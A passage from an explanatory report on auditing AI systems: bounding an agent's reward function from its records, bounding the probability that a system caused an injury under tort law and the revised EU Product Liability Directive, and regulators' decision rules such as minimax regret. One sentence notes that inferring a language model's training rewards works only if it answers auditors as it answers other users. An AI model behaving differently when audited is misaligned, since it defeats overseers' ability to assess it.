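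An auditor needs outside evidence of the agent's competence, because the same records cannot also establish how rational it is. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a method looking for the simplest combination of rewards and rationality always admits useless solutions. For instance, an agent that always takes action X may be choosing well under a reward that favors X, or always choosing the worst action under a reward that penalizes X. Its records are the same in both cases.

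### Sets from a fixed collection of records

Even an auditor with the right assumptions may be unable to calculate the feasible set, because it depends on where each action would have led, and an auditor working from fixed records can't try the actions the agent avoided. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) therefore estimate two sets in *Offline Inverse RL*. The larger set is meant to contain every reward function that could be right, like an outer bound, and the smaller set is meant to contain only reward functions that certainly fit. The true feasible set lies between them with high probability.

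In the X and Y example, suppose the auditor doesn't know whether the agent would have received Y one or two steps after refusing X. If the delay is one step, X is worth at least 0.9 times as much as Y, and if it is two steps, at least 0.81 times as much. The set of ratios compatible with a two-step delay is larger and includes 0.85, which the one-step set excludes. An auditor who wants to rule out an objective should check that it lies outside the larger set.

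Large environments are also harder to audit. Suppose an agent faces a million equally likely situations and has the same two actions in each. The second action earns nothing, and the first earns the same amount in every situation, somewhere between −1 and 1. If the agent always takes the first action, any amount from 0 to 1 fits its behavior. If it takes the second action in just one situation, only zero fits. The auditor might have to check all million situations to tell these cases apart. Lazzati and colleagues prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no method can avoid this problem in general, even if rewards follow a simple known form.

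### Scoring reward functions by compatibility

The same paper proposes scoring each reward function instead of classifying it as possible or impossible. The score is J*(r) − J(π, r), which is how much reward the agent would be giving up if r were its true reward function, so a score of zero means that r fits the agent's behavior perfectly.

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat a muffin, a cake or a bowl of soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward function gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another differs only in giving 0 for the muffin. Neither belongs to the feasible set for a perfect agent, since the cake would have been better under both. But their scores are 0.01 and 1, and believing the second would clearly be a worse mistake.

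Scores also make large environments manageable. In the example with a million situations, if the agent departs from its usual choice in only one, a reward of 1 for the first action has a score of just 0.000001. Missing that exception would barely change an auditor's estimate of the score, so a sample of situations is enough. In environments with a suitable structure, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features that describe a situation and an action, not on the number of situations.

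The algorithm checks one reward function at a time and reports whether its score is below a threshold the auditor chooses. This suits an auditor who has a specific suspicion, such as that a delivery robot puts speed above pedestrian safety. If the threshold is high, however, a reward function that matches the suspicion and one that matches the developer's denial may both score below it.

### Choosing for the whole set

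Sometimes an auditor has to give a single figure. Most existing methods pick one reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the figure that minimizes the largest possible error across all reward functions in the set.

They tested this in a simulation with an invented driver, Alice, on a three-lane road. She values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these values, only one demonstration and five comparisons consistent with them. From these it has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39.

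The feasible set allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The robust answer was off by 0.19, but nobody could calculate that error from the six pieces of feedback alone. The feedback also doesn't establish whether Alice prefers right or left, because the range includes zero.

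The robust estimate, which minimizes the worst-case error, can be a value known to be false. If an agent's weight on some quantity must be either 0 or 1, reporting 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, even though the weight cannot be 0.5. That may be acceptable for planning, but a court that wants to know what a system was pursuing needs to be told both possible weights.

### Several agents

When agents interact, an auditor can calculate a feasible set of rewards for each agent by treating the other agents' policies as part of that agent's environment. This assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, and the records may still omit the most interesting comparison.

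In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, a record of both hunters going for the stag shows that each prefers a share of the stag to leaving for a hare. A second record, of both hunting hares, shows that each prefers a hare to chasing the stag alone. Neither record involves a choice between sharing a stag and both hunting hares, so the auditor can't tell which of the two equilibria the hunters prefer. The auditor could settle this by assuming that a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. Otherwise the auditor needs to see the hunters in other circumstances, such as the regrouped pairs that Villin and Dimitrakakis studied.

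### Bounding the next action

A regulator may care less about an agent's objective than about how the agent will act when its circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, gives conditions under which an agent's past behaviour rules out some of its future actions.

The researchers assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a measure of success between 0 and 1 that the observer can see in the records. The researchers also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer must have seen the results of every action, so the agent must have experimented.

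In one medical example, an agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The results depend partly on blood pressure, which is in a certain range for 40% of patients. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that brings blood pressure into that range. The problem is to predict which treatment the agent will choose.

The records show how each treatment works for patients who were already in the range. They don't show how it would work for the other 60% after their blood pressure had changed. These patients are like the users who did not answer the satisfaction survey, and the same worst-case arithmetic applies:

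| Treatment | Successes among patients already in the range, as a share of all patients | Possible success rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The agent's preference gap is the success rate it expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. The gap lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the agent's choice. The researchers describe two models of the world that fit the records perfectly, and a grounded agent might believe either. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

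Their Theorem 1 turns this comparison into a general rule. Let z be the value that the change imposes, c the circumstances in which the agent acts and Y the utility. The lowest utility that the agent could expect from an action d is

L(d) = Ed[Y | c, z] × Pd(c, z) / [Pd(c, z) + 1 − Pd(z)],

and the highest utility that it could expect from an action d′ is

U(d′) = (Ed′[Y | c, z] × Pd′(c, z) + 1 − Pd′(z)) / [Pd′(c, z) + 1 − Pd′(z)].

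Here Pd and Ed are the probabilities and averages recorded when the agent took action d. The observer can exclude d′ if L(d) is greater than U(d′) for some other action d. If no action meets this condition, the observer cannot exclude any, because each would be the best choice in some model that fits the records.

### When the theorem excludes an action

The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common. Suppose that a share q of patients are naturally in the blood-pressure range, whichever treatment they receive. The theorem then excludes treatment 0 only if treatment 1's success rate among those patients is higher by more than (1 − q)/q:

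| Share already in the range | Lead that treatment 1 needs |
|---|---|
| 40% | Impossible |
| 60% | 67 points |
| 80% | 25 points |
| 90% | 11 points |

In the medical example, treatment 1 succeeds for all patients in the range and treatment 0 succeeds for half of them. If more than two thirds of patients were naturally in the range, this lead of 50 percentage points would be enough for the observer to be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0.

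Observing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds, provided that it is grounded in all of them. If the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how, the observer cannot use any record of its past behaviour to exclude any action, and the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1. Some information about the new environment may tighten these bounds. For example, if the agent and the observer know that the share of patients in the range has risen from 40% to 90%, the gap is at least −0.55 but could still be as high as 1.

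Relaxing the assumptions widens the possible range of the gap. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the recorded probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between two distributions), the researchers estimate by random sampling, which can miss the extremes, that the gap lies between −0.55 and 0.88. If the probabilities for each treatment may shift by 0.1, direct calculation gives a range of −0.6 to 0.9.

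The assumption about utility matters most to an auditor who doesn't know the agent's objective. A medical agent might have learned to pursue a different measure of health from the one in the records. If the two measures agree in at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes, the gap lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects them, the range is again −1 to 1. The theorem assumes that the objective is known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer it. An auditor who is unsure of the objective therefore has to allow for that uncertainty as well as the uncertainty the theorem already covers.

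### Perceived fairness and harm

In the same paper, the researchers examine whether an observer can infer from behaviour what an agent believes about the fairness of its decisions. They define the fairness gap as the improvement the agent would expect for members of one group if they had belonged to another group and received the same decision. If a decision gives members of the first group an average utility of 0.7, the gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3. Different records would shift this range, but it would always be one unit wide and include zero. An observer can therefore never prove from behaviour that the agent believes a decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

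The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, but a later theorem shows that behaviour does limit what an agent can believe about harm. By the paper's definition, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better with the alternative. Before the second drug, treatment 0 succeeded for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. A grounded agent that gives everyone treatment 1 may believe that it harms anywhere from none to 40% of them. If it gives everyone treatment 0, it must believe that it harms at least 20%, because treatment 1 succeeds for 20% more patients.

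These ranges follow from the definition. The theorem's printed formula gives 0% to 40% for both treatments, apparently because it bounds the share of patients who would recover whichever treatment they received.

### Language models

The DeepMind researchers cite growing evidence that large language models have internal models of the world, which would make such bounds relevant to language models. Inferring what a language model's training rewarded is a separate problem. To train one, developers usually start from an existing model, reward some answers more than others, and penalise the new model for departing too far from the old one.

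In a constructed example, an auditor asks a model the same question many times. It gives answer A 73% of the time and answer B 27% of the time. If training reached its optimum, then

log(odds of A after training) = log(odds of A before training) + (reward for A − reward for B)/α,

where α is the strength of the penalty. The reward difference that fits the records depends on how often the original model gave answer A:

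| Share of A before training | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 × α |
| 73% | 0 |
| 90% | −1.2 × α |

An auditor who knows only that the original share was between 50% and 90% can't tell which answer the training favoured. All three rows predict the finished model's answers equally well, so accurate predictions would not show that an inferred reward is right. If the developer has published the original model, the auditor can measure the original share in the first column and find the difference in units of α. Repeating this with other questions could show that training favoured polite answers twice as strongly as short ones, even if α remained unknown. This works only if the model answers the auditor as it answers other users.

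## Injury claims: bounds on the probability that a system caused the harm

Someone injured by an AI system can often claim damages without knowing the system's objective. Causation is usually harder to prove, because some users would have suffered the same harm without the system. Statistics about groups of users generally only bound the probability that the system caused a particular injury, and a court has to decide whether those bounds are enough.

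### What a claimant has to prove

The elements of a claim depend on the country and the type of claim. A bound on the system's objective is useful for some of these elements.

| Element | What the claimant must show | Use of a bound on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The product was less safe than people may expect | Some, if the objective explains the danger |
| Fault | The company did not take reasonable care | Some, if the company knew or should have known of the objective |
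| Intent | Someone at the company meant to cause the harm | Little, because a system's objective is not a person's purpose |
| Causation | The harm would not otherwise have happened | None directly |
| Amount | How much the harm cost | None |

In a hypothetical example, a fitness app sets daily training targets for runners. An auditor shows that the software puts at least half its weight on keeping people in the app and the rest on their health. This may help explain why the targets are too demanding, but it doesn't show whether a particular runner's stress fracture came from the targets or would have happened anyway.

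### The probability of causation

Suppose an experiment assigns the targets at random to half of a large group of runners. Over a year, 30% of the runners with targets have a fracture, compared with 10% of those without. What is the probability that a runner who had the targets and a fracture would have avoided the fracture without the targets?

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this the probability of necessity, and others call it the probability of causation. The experiment can't determine it exactly, because nobody sees the same runner both with and without the targets. Of every 100 runners, 30 would break a bone with the targets and 10 without. If those 10 would also break a bone with the targets, the targets caused the other 20 of the 30 fractures, or 67%. But the targets might also protect some runners, for example by making them rest. If they would protect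 all 10, they caused all 30 fractures.

In general, if r₁ is the risk with exposure and r₀ the risk without it,

(r₁ − r₀)/r₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − r₀)/r₁.

If the exposure lowers the risk, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound holds because the exposure can cause harm only to people who would otherwise have escaped it. Tian and Pearl prove that both bounds are sharp.

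Courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If we read that as a probability above one half, the bounds may or may not settle the matter:

| Risk with targets | Risk without | Probability of causation | Above one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.67 to 1 | Yes |
| 15% | 10% | 0.33 to 1 | Unknown |
| 80% | 70% | 0.13 to 0.38 | No |

The lower bound is above one half whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a doubled risk as the test for liability. They call this a conservative reading of the standard, because the true probability may exceed one half even if the risk has not doubled. In the second row, the targets could have caused every fracture.

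The upper bound falls below one half only if more than half of the people would have suffered the harm without the system. So these statistics alone cannot show that a system probably did not cause an uncommon injury.

Courts in France and other civil-law countries require a probability higher than one half, as Oliphant (2016) notes in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*. If a court required 90%, the lower bound would meet the standard only if exposure made the harm at least ten times as likely.

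### Chance, choice and prevention

The bounds are calculated as if the risks were known, but an expert has to estimate them from a sample. With 100 runners in each group, estimated risks of 30% and 10% give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.83 for the lower bound. With 1,000 in each group, the interval is 0.59 to 0.73.

An expert can narrow the bounds to a single value by assuming that the exposure never prevents the harm. The probability of causation then equals the lower bound. With risks of 15% and 10%, it would be 0.33 and the runner would lose. A company that advertises its targets as protecting some runners from injury undermines this assumption, which may help claimants.

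The bounds also assume that exposure is random, or as good as random. Runners who choose demanding targets may be keener than others and more likely to get hurt anyway. Tian and Pearl show that if such differences are possible, records of what people chose place no limit on the probability of causation. An experiment doesn't either, because the people who would choose the exposure may differ from the average participant. But the two sources together can be informative. The lower bound is then

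(harm rate in the population − harm rate if nobody were exposed) / share of the population both exposed and harmed.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it. From these figures alone, one might put the probability of causation at 0.125. Outside the experiment, half of the patients chose the drug. Of every 1,000 patients, 14 died without taking it and one died after taking it. The experiment implies that 14 in 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The 14 who died without it account for all of these deaths, so the one who took it would have survived without it, and the probability of causation is exactly 1.

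Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result and ignored sampling error. If the death rate without the drug had been 1.45%, the lower bound would have been 0.5, and at 1.5% it would have been zero. An experiment with 1,000 patients in each group would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for that rate, far too large to distinguish these cases. The method also requires both sets of patients to come from the same population.

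### Learning more about the claimant

Evidence about the kind of person the claimant is can narrow the bounds. Suppose that half of the runners are beginners, and that the overall risks are 15% and 10%:

| Runners | Risk with targets | Risk without | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 10% | 0.33 to 1 |
| Beginners | 12% | 4% | 0.67 to 1 |
| Experienced | 18% | 16% | 0.11 to 1 |

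A beginner can now meet the standard, although the figures for all runners were inconclusive.

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) notes that such a characteristic can help even if nobody knows whether the claimant has it. Suppose that half of all runners have weak bones, and the targets raise their risk from 6% to 24% while lowering everyone else's from 14% to 6%. The overall risk is still 15% with the targets and 10% without them. The targets must cause breaks in at least 18 of every 100 runners with weak bones, which is at least 9 of every 100 runners overall. Since 15 of every 100 runners given the targets break a bone, the probability of causation is at least 9/15, or 0.6, for a claimant whose bone strength is unknown.

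Evidence about mediators, the steps between a cause and its effect, often narrows the bounds less. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that it made her healthy is between 0.5 and 1. If researchers confirm every step in a long chain of similar steps from the medicine to her health, the range narrows only to between 0.58 and 1, however many steps there are.

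Observing a well-chosen step between treatment and outcome can reveal more. Suppose the treatment is a prescription, the only way to get a medicine that cures everyone who would otherwise stay ill. Ann had a one in three chance of being healthy anyway, so if she took the medicine, the probability that the prescription made her healthy is exactly two thirds. If she never took it, the probability is zero. Similarly, if the fitness app's logs show that an injured runner never saw the targets, the targets did not cause the fracture.

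Dawid and colleagues also consider which step an investigator should check. In a hypothetical row of 121 dominoes, the fall of each raises the probability of the next one falling from 0.5% to 99.5%. Someone pushed the first domino, and the last has fallen. The lower bound on the probability that the first brought down the last is 0.46. Learning that the second domino fell barely changes this bound, because its fall was nearly certain. Learning that the middle one fell raises the bound to just over one half. But if the middle domino is still standing, the bound drops to zero, so a claimant who asks for this evidence takes a risk.

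### Applying group statistics to one person

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark objected to using such figures in individual cases. They studied the American swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. According to Tian and Pearl, Freedman and Stark argued that evidence about a population may not prove what caused one person's illness because it leaves out much that is particular to that person. For example, an experienced runner who relied on the statistics for beginners would appear to have a strong case.

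Tian and Pearl reply that an expert who took every detail into account would always reach a probability of zero or one. They believe lawmakers chose the words "more probable than not" so that courts would use the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. They add that the probability of causation reflects two facts about the claimant, the exposure and the injury.

This is a good answer to a demand for complete information, but people can still dispute which group to use. A beginner who has had a fracture before belongs to at least two groups, and data on people with both characteristics may be scarce. Testimony about one person has a similar weakness, since a doctor who blames overtraining for a fracture also draws on what happened to other patients.

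### Risk figures in American cases

*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) gives the risks in several American cases. The bounds below come from applying Tian and Pearl's formulas to those risks, assuming that the groups compared did not differ in other ways.

| Case | Risk without → with | Lower bound | Upper bound | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manko* (vaccine) | 3.4 times as high | 0.71 | 1 | Full |
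| *McBride* (medical) | 15% → 30–35% | 0.50 to 0.57 | 1 | Full |
| *Renzi* (medical) | 42% → 70% | 0.40 | 0.83 | Partial |
| *Herskovits* (medical) | 61% → 75% | 0.19 | 0.52 | Partial |
| *Marder* (contraceptive device) | 3% → 3.9–5.7% | 0.23 to 0.47 | 1 | None |

*Manko* concerned the same vaccine and illness that Freedman and Stark studied. In *Marder*, the claimant lost because she had not shown that the device more likely than not caused her illness. The figures were still consistent with the device being the probable cause, since the upper bound on the probability of causation is 1.

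Rulings on expert evidence explicitly presented as bounds on the probability of causation are hard to find. *McBride* and *Marder* come close because the increased risk in each was a range. But the lowest figure in *McBride* was double the original risk and the highest in *Marder* was less than double, so neither range extended to both sides of that threshold.

### When the bounds include one half

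Ordinarily, a claimant who can't meet the standard of proof loses. If the fracture risk is 15% with the app and 10% without it, 1,000 runners using the app would have 150 fractures, 50 more than without it. No runner would recover anything, so the company would have too little reason to take care. If the risks are 30% and 10%, there would be 300 fractures, 200 more than without the app. All 300 injured runners could recover in full, and the company would then pay for more harm than it caused. Oliphant lists both problems among the criticisms of all-or-nothing proof.

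A less demanding test of causation avoids some of these difficulties. For instance, the "substantial factor" test in the Los Angeles social media trial does not correspond to any particular probability.

Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In a standard example, two hunters carelessly fire towards a bystander, and nobody can tell whose bullet hit. Each hunter has a 50% chance of being responsible, so neither is more likely than not to have caused the injury. Oliphant reports that American and Canadian courts make each hunter prove that the bullet was not his, and the German Civil Code has a similar rule. A court could treat two companies the same way if one of their delivery robots injured a pedestrian and no record showed whose robot it was.

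Oliphant considers the case for liability strongest when it is certain that someone's wrongdoing harmed the claimant, and weaker when the harm may have had an innocent cause, as with the runner's fracture. He suggests that the law might award only part of the loss in the weaker cases. English courts have used proportional liability for workers who developed an asbestos-related cancer after several employers exposed them to the dust.

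The best-known form of partial recovery is compensation for loss of a chance. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying, a doctor's negligence raises it to 100%, and the patient dies. If full damages would be $1 million, the family receives $400,000 for the lost 40% chance of survival. A 2015 survey cited by Pressman found that 24 American states had adopted some version of this rule and 17 had rejected it, generally for medical cases only. Most courts that use it define the injury as the lost chance rather than the death. This replaces the probability of causation, which can usually only be bounded, with a change in risk that an experiment can measure.

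Pressman would extend partial recovery to all injury claims. An injured runner would receive a third of the loss if the risks were 15% with the targets and 10% without them, and two thirds if they were 30% and 10%. In the first case, the total payment for 150 fractures would equal the full loss from 50, which is the net increase due to the app, even though nobody knows how many of the 150 the app caused. If the targets also prevented some fractures, the company in effect receives credit for them. Statistics can't show whether it deserves that credit, which is a question of fairness.

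Courts are often more flexible about the amount of a loss than about its cause. In *Story Parchment* (1931), the US Supreme Court held that once a claimant has shown that a wrong caused some damage, a jury may reasonably estimate the amount. German judges may also estimate a loss. If the runner clearly lost between €8,000 and €12,000 in earnings, the whole claim would not fail because the exact amount is uncertain.

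### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It explicitly treats software as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove fault. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The harms it covers do not include inflated prices or unfair loan refusals.

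The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and a causal link between the two, so comparing people who use the product with people who don't may be the wrong comparison. Suppose that 10% of runners break a bone without a running app, 20% with a version that sets sensible targets and 30% with the defective version. The defective version triples the risk compared with no app, which gives a lower bound of 0.67 on the probability of causation, but the bound falls to 0.33 when the comparison is with the sensible version.

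The claimant may be able to get better data from the defendant, because the court can order disclosure of relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. An AI company might have to disclose logs of what the claimant saw and did. It might also have to disclose experiments that gave randomly chosen users different versions of the system, which would provide estimates of the risks in the formulas.

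The directive also contains several presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect.
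- It presumes either or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, even after disclosure, and shows that they are likely.

An auditor's bound on the system's objective could help with the first of these if the safety rule limited how much weight the system could give engagement, as some proposals for social media feeds would.

The second presumption can reverse the outcome when the bounds include one half. Suppose a runner proves that the app was defective and that fractures are a typical result of excessive training targets. With bounds of 0.33 to 1, the runner would normally lose. Under the presumption, the company has to show that the defect probably did not cause the fracture, and the same bounds don't show that. The company could look for evidence about this runner, such as a log showing that the runner never read the targets. It could also try to prove that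 the defect never prevents fractures, which would put the probability that it caused this one at 0.33.

The effect of the third presumption depends on what "likely" means, and the directive's articles give no figure. If "likely" means a probability above one half, bounds of 0.33 to 1 are not enough. The presumption would then mainly help claimants in countries that normally require stronger proof. If a lower probability is enough, the presumption could help claimants everywhere in the EU.

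### National laws and the withdrawn AI proposal

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, under a correction published in May 2026. Some summaries still say after 9 December, which would leave products first sold on 9 December under neither law, because the old rules cover only products from before that date.

Many countries were late in passing the national laws the directive requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had begun, while 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. It did not count Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly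 against a private company, so delays may leave some claimants without the new presumptions. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions may also differ. The directive bars countries from adopting stricter or looser rules unless it expressly allows this, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found diverging interpretations in the drafts published by June 2026. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the third presumption, which makes the presumption easier to use. The firm considers national lawmakers free to make this change, but a defendant might argue that the directive forbids it.

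Disclosure was the main point of dispute in Germany. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, a business representative called for better protection of trade secrets, while a consumer representative wanted claimants to have access to evidence before going to court. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted whether a national parliament had the power to require disclosure from third parties (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman, the final law nevertheless allows courts to order third parties, including software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to provide evidence, although they can refuse to reveal trade secrets. Defendants may also have to compile new documents from information they already hold, which could matter for causation if a company has the data to calculate injury rates but has never done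 so.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI systems, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan by faulty software, must therefore rely on other laws. Where those laws require proof of fault, national rules mostly decide who bears the burden of proof.

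## Regulators: choosing an action when harm is only bounded

A regulator chooses a rule for everyone who uses a system, while a court hearing an injury claim asks what happened to one person. The regulator therefore mainly needs to know which available action is best, and it may be able to tell without knowing the system's exact objective or how much harm it does. For example, if a system costs each user between €1 and €6 a year and restricting it costs nothing, restriction is better anywhere in that range. But if the range includes both harm and benefit, the data don't show which action is better.

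### Ranking actions whose effects are uncertain

Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, estimates the ranking of policies directly, instead of estimating each policy's effect and then comparing the estimates, as economists usually do. When the data only bound the effects, an analyst can rank some pairs of policies but not others. Kasy calls the result an identified ranking.

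In a constructed example, half of a platform's users are minors and half are adults. A regulator could make the platform switch off a recommendation feature. Each minor would gain between 2 and 6, and each adult between −1 and 1. The average gain across all users would be between 0.5 and 3.5 if the feature were switched off for everyone, and between 1 and 3 if it were switched off only for minors. Both policies are better than doing nothing, but the regulator can't rank them because they differ only in how they treat adults, who may gain or lose.

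A tight budget can make the ranking easier. Suppose the regulator can enforce the restriction for only half of the users, and each user costs the same to cover. Protecting a minor always gains more than protecting an adult, so the regulator should spend the whole budget on minors. But if adults might gain as much as 3, the two groups might gain equally, and the regulator could not rank any two ways of dividing the budget. Kasy proves that no two ways can be ranked exactly when the data are consistent with each group's gain being proportional to the cost of treating it.

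The ranking also depends on what the regulator wants to achieve. Kasy's example is Project STAR, an American experiment that assigned children at random to small or large classes, although some then switched. Random assignment alone was not enough to rank the policies he considered, but he could rank some of them with further assumptions, such as that a smaller class never lowers a child's score. Moving teachers to poor pupils was clearly an improvement if the aim was to raise the lowest scores, but its effect on the highest scores was ambiguous.

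### When the range includes zero

When even unlimited data would leave both positive and negative effects possible, the regulator faces what *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls ambiguity. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) compares several rules for choosing under ambiguity.

In another constructed example, an audit finds that leaving an AI system unrestricted causes a net harm between −2 and 6 per user, where a negative harm is a benefit. Restricting the system causes zero net harm.

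One rule uses decision regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true state of the world. This differs from the learning regret in the ad auctions. If the true harm is 6 per user and the regulator does nothing, its regret is 6 per user. If the true harm is −2 and the regulator restricts the system, its regret is 2, the benefit each user loses.

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
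|---|---|---|
| Worst case (maximin) | A loss of 6 without restriction, 0 with it | Restrict for everyone |
| Average, with every harm from −2 to 6 equally likely | An expected loss of 2 without restriction, 0 with it | Restrict for everyone |
| Minimax regret | The greatest regret from each possible choice | Restrict for 75% of users |

To find the 75%, let s be the share of users for whom the regulator restricts the system. Regret per user is 6(1 − s) if the harm is 6 and 2s if the harm is −2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.75, where both are 1.5. Regret per user could be as high as 2 if the regulator restricts the system for everyone, and as high as 6 if it restricts the system for nobody.

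Manski compares this split to an investor's decision to hold several assets. The regulator is certain to make the wrong choice for some users, but avoids making it for all of them. Manski argues that a choice with small maximum regret is attractive because it is close to the best one whatever the truth is. However, the rule does not depend on how likely each value is. A regulator who considers a benefit of 2 barely possible has little reason to leave a quarter of users unprotected.

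The first two rules agree here because of the particular numbers. If the range were −2 to 1, a regulator using the worst case would still restrict the system for everyone, while one using the average would not restrict it, since the expected harm is −0.5. A regulator using minimax regret would restrict it for a third of users. If the range were 1 to 6, a regulator using any of the three rules would restrict it for everyone. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), minimax regret assigns everyone to one treatment only if that treatment is better under every possibility the data allow.

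Records of what firms chose to do rarely meet this condition without further assumptions. Suppose that firms have restricted a system in half of their markets, where 70% of users are satisfied, compared with 60% in the other half. If a regulator knows nothing about why firms chose those markets, satisfaction could be anywhere from 35% to 85% if the system were restricted everywhere, and from 30% to 80% if it were restricted nowhere. Restricting it everywhere rather than nowhere might therefore lower satisfaction by as much as 45 points or raise it by as much as 55. A regulator using minimax regret would restrict the system in only 55% of markets, even though recorded satisfaction was ten points higher where firms had restricted it.

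Sampling error is another reason to split. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares regret before averaging it over possible samples, which gives large mistakes more weight. Under this criterion, the best rule always treats only a fraction of people, however narrow the range. The fraction rises smoothly as the estimated effect grows relative to its standard error.

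### What further evidence is worth

A regulator can estimate how useful evidence would be before ordering it by listing the ranges that could remain once the evidence is in. Suppose the regulator in the example could demand the software's logged probabilities of choosing each action or the company's cost records, or order a large experiment. For a range from −a to b, the smallest achievable maximum regret is ab/(a + b). The results below are invented.

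| Evidence | Possible ranges afterwards | Maximum regret after the least helpful result | Expected gain if all harms are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to 6 | 1.50 | – |
| Logged probabilities | −2 to 4, or 4 to 6 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Cost records | −2 to 1, or 1 to 6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Large experiment | The exact harm | 0 | 0.25 |

The logged probabilities would never change the decision of a regulator who uses the average, because the expected harm is above zero in both ranges. But if the cost records narrowed the range to between −2 and 1, the regulator would lift the restriction, for an expected gain of 0.5 per user. There is a 3/8 chance of this result, so the records are worth about 0.19 per user.

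A regulator who uses minimax regret would value the cost records more highly than one who uses the average. If the records cost 0.30 per user to obtain and check, they would reduce the greatest possible regret from 1.5 to 0.97, including that cost, but they would be too expensive for the regulator who uses the average. A regulator who considers only the worst case would pay for none of the evidence, because restriction already guarantees a result of zero and no evidence can improve that guarantee. This seems a serious weakness in a rule for an authority that can order companies to produce data.

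An experiment on part of the population may be enough to settle the choice, because its results bound the average harm for everyone, as the answers to the satisfaction survey did. Suppose that an experiment in markets with 60% of the users finds an average harm of 3, and that the average harm in the other markets is between −2 and 6. The overall average is then between 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2, so restriction is the best action across that range. An experiment that found the same harm would have settled the choice if it covered more than 40% of users.

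Splitting users between the two actions also produces evidence. If the regulator picks the 75% at random, the other 25% serve as a comparison group. Manski proposes recalculating the split each period from the latest range, which he calls adaptive diversification. If the first year's results narrowed the range to −1 to 5, the regulator would next restrict the system for 83% of users. Manski suggests that centralised health services, such as Britain's National Health Service, could use this method.

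The method assumes that each year's users respond as the previous year's did and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's result. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems in markets. Sellers adapt to a restriction, and users of a restricted feed may still see posts written to rank well in the unrestricted one. Assigning whole markets instead of individual users reduces the second problem but not the first.

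### Treating similar people differently

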